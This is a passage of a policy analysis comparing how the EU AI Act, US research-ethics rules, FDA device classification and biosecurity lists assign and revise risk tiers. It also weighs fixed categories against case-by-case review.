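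The U.S. government has issued its policies on dual-use research at irregular intervals. The July 2026 policy requires it to review the rules at least every four years, taking account of new technology and problems in applying them. The White House science office leads the review, and the first is due by July 2030. No policy in this series has gone more than seven years without a successor, and the 2024 version was halted before it took effect, so a change of president may affect revisions more than the timetable does.

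### Adding a use to the AI Act's list

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission add a use to the high-risk list in Annex III without new legislation. The use must fall within one of the list's eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission makes either change through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time.

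Several organisations have told the Commission that the list does not clearly cover software that landlords use to screen tenants. The Commission treats this question as part of the area of essential services, so it could add such software if it found the risk comparable to that of, for example, software that assesses creditworthiness. A companion chatbot does not seem to fit any of the eight areas, so the Commission would have to propose a new one, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass a law.

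The timetable also differs. Under *Article 112*, the European Commission must assess the listed uses and the prohibited practices every year, but it does not have to assess the areas until August 2028, and then only every four years. If it recommended an area for companion chatbots in August 2028 and lawmakers acted as fast as they did on the 2026 amendments, which took eight months from proposal to signature, the new area would become law in spring 2029. If they took as long as they did over the original Act, it would become law at the end of 2031. The Commission can propose a law sooner but does not have to.

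General-purpose models have separate revision rules. Under Article 51, the Commission can change the computation threshold, currently 10^25 operations, by delegated act. Under Article 52, it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, including after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It can also accept a provider's argument that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers. The 2026 amendments did not change either article or the threshold.

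### What the first yearly review found

The European Commission completed its first yearly review in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) proposed no change to the high-risk list. The Commission had consulted national governments, invited public comments and searched the OECD's database of news reports about AI incidents.

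The database held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The Commission set aside almost half of them because they fell outside the Act or because other EU laws covered them, and about a tenth because they involved regulated products such as medical devices. It examined roughly 1,140 incidents, about 30 per cent of the total, more closely. About 760 of these resembled prohibited practices, and the other 380 or so fell within one of the eight high-risk areas.

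Among the incidents in the high-risk areas, the Commission found a "considerable number" that the listed uses did not clearly cover. Many involved political disinformation, usually fake videos and images. These incidents fall within the area of democratic processes, so the Commission could have used Article 7 to add a use that covers them. It chose to monitor the problem instead, partly because other EU laws deal with political advertising and online platforms. It rejected some other candidates on the merits, such as cameras that detect traffic offences, because their consequences are milder than those of the systems already listed under law enforcement.

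The method was poorly suited to finding new kinds of harm. An incident received a closer look only if it resembled a prohibited practice or fell within an existing area. If a companion chatbot made a lonely user more dependent without manipulating them, the incident would have met neither condition, and the Commission would have set it aside before asking how serious it was. This limitation follows from the Act's timetable, which postpones the question of new areas to 2028, but it means the yearly review can fix gaps within existing areas much more easily than it can address harms that fall outside them.

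One government and several organisations raised companion and therapy chatbots. The Commission agreed that most therapy chatbots match no listed use. It noted that the most harmful ones might be illegal already and that a chatbot marketed as treating a mental illness would probably count as a medical device. For the rest, it wanted more evidence, especially once the high-risk rules start to apply.

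Most governments also thought it too early to change the list, since the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. That is a sensible reason not to remove a use, because nobody yet knows how well the duties work, but it is a weaker reason not to add one. Enforcing the duties on recruitment software will reveal little about therapy chatbots, which the duties will not cover.

The public consultation is also weak evidence that people are content with the list. About 20 per cent of the 547 respondents suggested additions or questioned the areas, and the Commission counted the rest as satisfied, including those who had not answered the question.

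### What the Digital Omnibus moved

While the Commission was finishing its review, lawmakers were amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which they adopted in July 2026. The Omnibus changed the tiers in several ways but left Annex III unchanged.

The package expanded the top tier by banning AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The part on non-consensual images is now in force, according to EUbusiness's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).

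Other amendments narrowed the high-risk tier. The European Parliament and Council tightened the definition of a safety component and excluded AI in products that need an independent assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

AI that keeps a factory robot from hitting a worker remains in the Act's high-risk tier, but most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028, and workers will be as well protected as before only if it copies them faithfully. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the package, called the change limited, with clear safeguards. By August 2027 the Commission must also decide where other product laws already offer equal protection, so that it can limit the Act's duties for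 those products too.

The postponement of the high-risk duties has a similar effect. Until December 2027, software that ranks job applicants is classified as high-risk, but almost none of the high-risk duties apply to it.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) dismissed the changes as more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. The criticism is fair for Annex III systems such as recruitment software, whose sellers will eventually face much the same duties as before. But it understates the changes for makers of machinery, who will answer to a different law, and for makers of "nudification" apps, who have lost the EU market.

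### Medical devices start in the strictest class

In the AI Act, a system that appears on no list falls into the laxest tier. American law, by contrast, puts a new type of medical device with no equivalent on the market in the strictest of three classes, class III, which usually requires clinical trials before sale. Since 1997, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to move such a device to a lower class through the De Novo route. The manufacturer must show that lighter controls would give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category in class I or II, with rules written for that type of device.

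The FDA used this route in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. In the company's test on 900 patients at ten clinics, the software detected about 87 per cent of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the other patients. The FDA placed it in class II and created a category for retinal diagnostic software. In 2020 a competing product, EyeArt, entered the market after its maker showed that it was substantially equivalent to IDx-DR, a quicker process than starting in class III.

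Under the De Novo route, a manufacturer that believes its device is in too strict a class has a reason to pay for a trial, because it can profit if the trial succeeds. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to show that an unlisted use is dangerous enough to add to the list, and the people harmed by that use seldom have the money or data to help. The provider has both but gains nothing by proving that its product belongs in a stricter tier.

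A strict default delays harmless products, and it is practical only if new types are rare enough for officials to examine each one. The FDA grants a few dozen De Novo requests a year. European companies probably launch far more new kinds of AI system than that, and most are no more dangerous than a spam filter. Starting all of them in the high-risk tier would overwhelm the authorities. A narrower default might work better, such as one that covers only unlisted systems that form emotional relationships with children.

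The evidence behind a category can also weaken as new devices are added. Each new device has to resemble an earlier one, which may have qualified the same way, so after several steps a product could differ considerably from the one the original trial tested. And a strict default applies only to products that meet the definition of a device. A company that markets a therapy chatbot as a wellness product may avoid the FDA's classes altogether, just as the Commission found that it could avoid the EU's medical device rules.

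The Common Rule also has a strict default. The full committee reviews any study that the rule covers and does not exempt, unless the study fits the expedited list. That list names safe procedures, whereas Annex III names dangerous uses. If HHS neglects the expedited list, new harmless procedures will go to full committees unnecessarily, but if the Commission neglects Annex III, new harmful uses will escape the duties that apply to listed uses.

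### The routes side by side

| Route | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Direction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Agencies choose to reopen it | HHS and 15 other agencies | Reasons that answer public comments; no fixed test of risk | Up or down | July 2011 to January 2019 |
| Expedited list | Evaluation at least every eight years | Health secretary | That listed procedures normally pose minimal risk | Up or down | List dates from 1998; replacement drafted in 2017 |
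| Select agent list | Review at least every two years | Health and agriculture departments | Severity, spread, available treatments | Up or down | SARS virus: proposed in 2009, listed in 2012 |
| 2026 dual-use policy | Review at least every four years | White House science office | New risks and problems in applying the policy | Up or down | First review due by July 2030 |
| AI Act: listed uses | Yearly assessment | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | To add, risk equal to that of listed uses; to remove, no loss of protection | Up or down, within eight areas | First review took almost 22 months and changed nothing |
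| AI Act: new areas and prohibitions | Assessment every four years for areas, yearly for prohibitions | Parliament and Council | No fixed test for lawmakers | Up or down | Omnibus: eight months from proposal to signature |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Provider's notification, expert alert or Commission's initiative | Commission | The model's capabilities and reach | Up by designation, down by rebuttal | Reassessment possible six months after designation |
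| De Novo | Manufacturer's request | FDA | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under lighter controls | Down | Target of 150 days, excluding time spent waiting for the manufacturer |

### Does revision follow scandal?

Critics of regulation often claim that officials revise their categories after a scandal rather than on a schedule. American research ethics began with a scandal. In 1972 journalists revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis to study the disease. Two years later Congress passed the law behind the modern system of review boards. Wolinetz traces the select agent programme directly to the anthrax attacks of 2001, and notes that a series of laboratory incidents in 2014 led the White House to order a review of the whole system.

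The EU's new ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes is the most recent example. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it, and Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council added it the following March. In between, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexual images of real people. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and dates the political agreement to March 11, 2026.

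The Commission could have reached the same conclusion first through its yearly review, because it had the evidence before the scandal broke. The review's incident data ended in May 2025, and organisations complained about AI-generated nude images in a consultation that closed that July. The Commission found from this material that the existing prohibitions did not cover systems that generate such images. But it published its finding of a "potential regulatory gap" ten weeks after lawmakers had agreed to close it.

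Other revisions had little to do with scandal. Changes in research methods and complaints about paperwork drove the 2018 Common Rule. European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the original AI Act because the technology had changed, and later postponed the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards were late. A routine review led to the removal of *Brucella* from the select agent list. NIH has amended its guidelines on genetic engineering dozens of times since 1976, which Wolinetz attributes to the fact that they are guidance, which officials can change more easily than a regulation.

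Scandals do not always change the tiers. The outcry over Facebook's experiment came in 2014, while the Common Rule was being revised. The final rule still did not cover private companies that pay for their own research, and it created an exemption for harmless behavioural experiments. Lawsuits over companion chatbots have not changed Annex III either.

Scandal therefore explains when rules become stricter better than it explains when they are revised in general. In these examples, rules usually became stricter after a shocking event and looser after complaints from the people who had to follow them. SARS is a partial exception, because a deadly outbreak led to a listing only after nine years. The pattern makes sense because researchers and companies feel the burden of a strict tier every day, while people harmed by a lax one may not know that a tier was involved. But the examples are few,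 and scandals that led to new rules are easier to remember than those that didn't.

Wolinetz also warns against assuming that a reactive policy must be rash. Biosecurity policies responded to the threats of their day, but "none of them were assembled in haste", and each took years of consultation. The ban on sexual images moved much faster. It probably helped that lawmakers already had a bill open that they could attach it to, and that few legitimate businesses stood to lose. Lawmakers could have added a rule for companion chatbots to the same bill, but the rule would have had to separate the chatbots that harm people from the many that do not.

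## Would case-by-case judgement do better than tiers?

A regulator who wanted to restrict harmful companion chatbots and leave the rest alone could examine each product separately. Critics of tiers think case-by-case judgement would avoid many of the errors that broad categories cause. But it would take far more work and rely on reviewers who often disagree with one another.

### The case against fixed categories

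*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) supports regulating AI by risk but argues that the EU's AI Act does it badly. The Act lists dangerous uses in advance, so nobody has to assess how dangerous a particular system is before it enters a tier. A tool that only finds duplicate entries in a dataset can fall under the high-risk list because of the sector that uses it, unless its provider documents an exception.

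Ebers also thinks the Act regulates some systems too little. Health software that doesn't qualify as a medical device may stay out of the high-risk tier even if it affects patients' bodies or mental health. Another of his examples, self-driving cars, is less convincing because vehicles have their own safety laws. A more general problem is that the Act requires a risk management system only for products already in the high-risk tier, so the provider of a lower-tier product never has to carry out the assessment that might show it is misclassified.

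Another complaint is that the AI Act pays too little attention to benefits. Suppose one medical program detects 95 of every 100 tumours but nobody can explain its results, while another that doctors can follow detects 85. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the ten extra tumours outweigh the lack of explanation. Ebers found it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument. Considering benefits would help here, but it would also give reviewers something else to disagree about, as it does under the US dual-use policy of July 2026.

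Ebers's criticism of the evidence behind the categories is stronger. The European Commission relied heavily on public consultations, some with closed questions and suggested answers, and admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm was scarce. The European Parliament and the Council then added categories with little or no explanation. The Commission's first yearly review has since added some evidence, but mostly about harms close to the existing categories.

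The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported Ebers's research, which he says reflects his own independent views. Despite his criticism of the tiers, he proposes to keep and improve them. He wants the Commission to use its existing powers to base the high-risk list on better evidence and to weigh benefits separately.

### Scoring a skin test against everyday life

Kaye (2019), in *The ethical justification for inclusion of neonates in pragmatic randomized clinical trials*, objects that most research ethics boards divide studies into only two groups, minimal risk and more than minimal risk. A study just over the line may then receive the same scrutiny as the riskiest. Kaye would rather have boards assess risk on a continuous scale.

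Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (2010), offer a way to judge research risks with data instead of intuition. Reviewers first list the harms a procedure could cause. They then rate each harm on a seven-level scale from negligible to catastrophic and estimate how likely it is. Finally, they compare that likelihood with that of an equally serious harm from an acceptable everyday activity. If none of the procedure's harms is notably more likely than its everyday counterpart, the procedure is no riskier than the activity.

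Rid and colleagues applied these steps to allergy skin testing, in which a clinician pricks the skin with substances that may cause a reaction. They found six possible harms, which a small group of clinicians and a philosopher assigned to levels. The table shows the estimates. The range of 2 to 5 covers moderate and severe reactions together.

| Level of harm | Skin test, cases per 100,000 | Everyday comparison, cases per 100,000 |
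|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Brief pain: about 100,000; local itching: about 50,000 | Bruise: about 100,000 |
| Small | Hay fever symptoms or hives: 11 to 30 | Common cold: about 22,000 |
| Moderate | Asthma symptoms or low blood pressure: 2 to 5 | Broken or dislocated bone in a surfing contest: about 70 |
| Significant | Reaction that requires a breathing tube: within the same 2 to 5 | Torn knee ligament at sports practice: about 8 |
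| Catastrophic | Death: about 0, with one reported case | Death on a riskier car trip: about 0.2 |

No harm from the skin test is more likely than its everyday counterpart, so the test poses minimal risk by this method. Only 23 per cent of the IRB chairs whom Shah and colleagues surveyed had put it in that tier. Liver biopsy, however, poses more than minimal risk by the same method, because major bleeding that requires a transfusion occurs in 160 to 733 of every 100,000 patients, more than twice the rate of broken bones in the surfing contest.

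The result depends heavily on the choice of everyday activity. If the reviewers had chosen a sport five times safer than the one in the table, the figure for torn ligaments would be 1.6 per 100,000. The skin test might then exceed minimal risk, although it would be no more dangerous. Each level also uses a different activity, and people do not usually take a car trip and enter a surfing contest on the same day. Rid and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine which activities are acceptable comparisons.

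The method also works best for familiar procedures. Doctors have performed skin tests and liver biopsies for decades, but nobody has comparable records for a new kind of brain implant. Rid and colleagues suggest that reviewers be more cautious when the evidence is weak. Their scale gives no examples of social or economic harm, because the seriousness of such harms depends too much on circumstances, so it would be of little use to a board assessing a leaked survey about drug use or a chatbot posing as a trauma counsellor.

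Even with good data, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, reports that researchers still have not agreed on a number for a "greater than minimal" likelihood of death or illness. Serious adverse events in past trials occurred at a rate below 0.2 per cent, but that figure does not show how much higher the risk in a new trial could acceptably be.

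Rid and colleagues propose that regional or national committees publish default ratings, so that local boards would not each have to repeat these calculations. Local boards could adjust the ratings if their circumstances were unusual. Rid and colleagues cite evidence that some American boards had as little as eight minutes to review a new study. The method begins by examining each procedure, but it would still produce a list of procedures and their tiers, backed by better evidence than the present one. They had not yet tested whether committees could use the method.

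### The case for tiers

Kaplow explains why it can make sense to settle a question in advance. A rule usually takes more effort to write than a standard, because its writers have to work out the answers before any case arises. A standard takes more effort to use, because people have to interpret it before they act, and officials have to interpret it again when they judge those actions.

Suppose a rule takes 5,000 hours to research and write, while a standard takes 200. A reviewer needs one hour for each case under the rule and nine hours under the standard. The rule saves eight hours per case, so it makes up for its extra 4,800 hours after 600 cases. If the rule also leads to more mistakes, and the extra mistakes do harm equivalent to losing three hours per case on average, the net saving falls to five hours and the rule needs 960 cases to make up the difference. If that harm is equivalent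 to eight hours or more per case, the rule never makes up the extra hours.

Rules therefore suit cases that are frequent and similar. IRBs review large numbers of surveys and blood draws, so a good list should save a lot of work. The 2017 US framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens produced so few reviews that experts could easily have judged each proposal individually. It is harder to tell whether rules suit AI, because there are many systems but they change quickly. If an agency reviews 300 systems a year and has to rewrite its rule every 18 months, the rule in the example will cover only 450 cases, too few to justify writing it.

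Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can have many exceptions, and an official can apply a vague standard crudely. A more detailed rule might therefore be enough to fix some of the over-inclusion that Ebers criticises. If tools that find duplicates are harmless, the Commission could name them as exempt, which would take much less work than examining every such tool.

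People are also more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A small company can check whether recruitment is on a list, but it may need a lawyer to predict whether an official will consider its software dangerous. Two companies with the same product should receive the same answer, but under case-by-case review the answer could depend on which official reads the file. A published list is also easier to enforce, as the select agent programme shows.

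Tiers may also make lobbying harder, because a company that wants an exemption from a published rule has to persuade lawmakers to change it for everyone. Under case-by-case review, the company can argue its own case in private. A large company might even launch a product first and then tell officials that a strict decision would be too disruptive. But with tiers, some of this lobbying just happens earlier, while lawmakers are writing them. According to Ebers, France and Germany successfully lobbied for a computation threshold in the AI Act that would leave the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

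The strongest argument for tiers is that even case-by-case review needs them. Officials cannot look closely at every survey, microbe and spam filter, so they need a proxy to choose which to examine. The practical choice is therefore how much to decide in this first sorting and how much to leave to later judgement.

### Do precise rules make reviewers agree?

The evidence from research ethics and biosecurity seems to favour precise rules. IRB chairs disagreed about which procedures pose minimal risk, and the experts in the Stanford and iGEM study often disagreed about how to manage risky projects. Case-by-case review would require judgements like these about many more activities.

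But nursing homes are a counterexample. Australia introduced 31 broad standards for them in 1987, including a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected such vague standards to produce inconsistent ratings. To test this, they had an experienced nurse inspect homes at the same time as the government team, without discussing the standards with them. Only one of the 50 homes they planned to include refused.

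The nurse's total scores were very similar to the government team's, with a reliability coefficient of 0.93 out of 1. On the supposedly subjective question of whether a home was homelike, the nurse and the team chose the same one of three ratings 88 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent after they had talked. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that the Australian ratings were "by a wide margin" more reliable than American ones, which relied on more detailed rules. They attributed the difference partly to the breadth of the Australian standards, which let inspectors consider the whole situation and discuss it.

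The result does not transfer easily to IRBs or dual-use committees. The inspectors visited the same building and could see how staff treated residents, while an ethics board has to forecast what a study will do from a written plan. Small disagreements can also cancel out when 31 ratings are added into a total score, which can't happen with a single decision about a tier. The inspectors in each comparison came from the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states. Such inconsistency would be a problem for a law that 27 EU countries have to enforce.

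They also warn that consistent ratings can be wrong. If a 12-inch ruler is really 13 inches long, everyone who uses it will get the same wrong measurement. Similarly, reviewers using the old list of 15 agents could all agree that horsepox was not on it and still misjudge its risk.

Detailed rules do not guarantee consistency either. Food inspectors work from detailed health codes, yet a study published by the Cato Institute had to allow for "well-documented differences in inspection stringency by inspector". Some employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study struggled with the AI Act's list of product laws. Precision helps most when the reviewer can check a simple fact, such as whether a study collects nail clippings, and much less when each term leads to another legal definition.

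Case-by-case judgement is most likely to work when trained reviewers can examine the same facts and talk to each other. It might therefore be better for inspecting an AI product already in use than for predicting the effects of a new one. But a product in use may have harmed someone before reviewers inspect it.

### Whose harms count?

Fry has a more basic objection. Sorting by risk requires regulators to decide which outcomes are worse, and Fry argues that such decisions tend to reflect the interests of powerful groups. Some harms, such as the loss of wildlife and an increase in poverty, are also hard to compare at all. For the newest AI systems, Fry thinks both the harms and their probabilities may be unknown, so assigning a tier implies more knowledge than anyone has.

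Ebers raises the related problem that a calculation for society as a whole can justify a severe injury to one person on the basis of small benefits to many others. In his view, an act either violates someone's fundamental rights or does not, so a scale from minor to serious is the wrong way to assess it.

Rid and colleagues' scale shows how values enter even a careful method. It ranks the loss of a finger alongside a psychotic episode as a "major" harm, a ranking a violinist might dispute. It assumes an average, healthy adult, and 43 experts helped to choose the examples. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* supports comparing research risks with everyday risks, but accepts that anyone defending this approach must explain which children's daily lives should count and why those lives are a fair comparison.

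The best defence of tiers is that case-by-case reviewers have to make value judgements too. An official who approves a risky project has decided that its benefits outweigh the harm it might do to people, and may never write this down. With tiers, that decision is in a published rule that anyone can read and challenge. Lawmakers can also protect some rights absolutely and use degrees of risk for everything else, as the AI Act does by prohibiting social scoring.

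This reply is a good reason not to replace tiers with unrestricted discretion, but it does not show that the present tiers cover the right harms. A consultation with suggested answers gives people little chance to mention a harm that officials have overlooked. A published rule is easier to challenge only for people who know it affects them.

### Five designs in between

A rule can list familiar dangers and add a catch-all clause that describes the rest in general terms. This reduces under-inclusion, because a scientist cannot avoid review by choosing an unlisted relative of a listed virus. But reviewers may interpret the clause differently, which makes classification less consistent, and cautious reviewers may apply it to harmless work. The 2024 US policy on dual-use research combined a list with a general category, but the government halted it before anyone could measure its errors. The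 AI Act similarly lets the Commission move general-purpose models below the computation threshold into the stricter class. Giving one body this power avoids conflicting decisions, but a dangerous model stays in the laxer class until the Commission notices it.

Another option is to presume that an activity belongs in a certain tier and let someone prove otherwise. Presuming the stricter tier and letting companies rebut that should reduce over-inclusion, but it will also increase under-inclusion, because companies will try whenever they have a plausible argument. The AI Act's exceptions for listed uses work this way, although they will have no practical effect until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The results depend heavily on who checks the argument. Under the AI Act a provider can rely on its own conclusion, while under the De Novo route for medical devices the FDA decides. The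 Common Rule presumes the more lenient tier, treating studies on the expedited list as minimal risk unless a reviewer finds otherwise. This should prevent some needless full reviews, but it is unclear how often reviewers have overridden the presumption when they should have.

A strict default for anything new is the most direct protection against novel harms, because nobody has to foresee and list them first. But most new activities are harmless, so the default puts many of them under strict rules they don't need. The De Novo route has corrected some of these errors for medical devices, where new types are rare enough for officials to examine each one.

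Strict rules can also move a danger to a setting with less oversight. Kaye argues that rules meant to protect newborn babies keep them out of trials, so doctors treat seriously ill babies with medicines nobody has properly tested on newborns. A trial would expose some babies to risk, but it would show whether the medicine works. A strict default for research does not protect these babies if doctors can give them the same medicine as ordinary care.

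Sector-specific rules let people who know an industry write its categories. Hacker and colleagues recommend moving the AI Act towards such rules, including a separate law on AI in employment. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported their study. Separate rules should reduce over-inclusion where general duties fit an industry badly or repeat its existing ones. For example, Ebers found that the EU's machinery law and the AI Act had different record-keeping requirements for intelligent machines. The July 2026 amendments are meant to remove this overlap, but the Commission still has to write the new machinery requirements, so there are no results yet.

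The main danger of sector rules is scope exclusion, because some products, such as therapy chatbots sold for wellness, do not clearly belong to any sector. Adding sectors would create more gaps between them, and some of Hacker and colleagues' interviewees described companies positioning themselves to minimise their exposure to regulation.

Lawmakers could also make a tier expire unless officials renew it. Officials would then have to defend strict tiers regularly, which would reduce over-inclusion by tiers that have outlived their purpose. But a strict tier could also lapse while it was still needed because an agency was late. If NIH's suspensions of possible gain-of-function research had expired when the government missed its deadline for a new policy, all the projects could have resumed without anyone deciding whether they were safe. Most of the tuberculosis researchers would have welcomed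 this, but any dangerous project could have resumed too.

An expiry date on a lax tier would have the opposite effect. If the Common Rule's expedited list lapsed whenever the health department missed an evaluation, thousands of routine studies could need full committee review. None of the main tiers in these three fields appears to expire automatically, so nobody has tested whether the threat of expiry would make agencies revise their categories on time.
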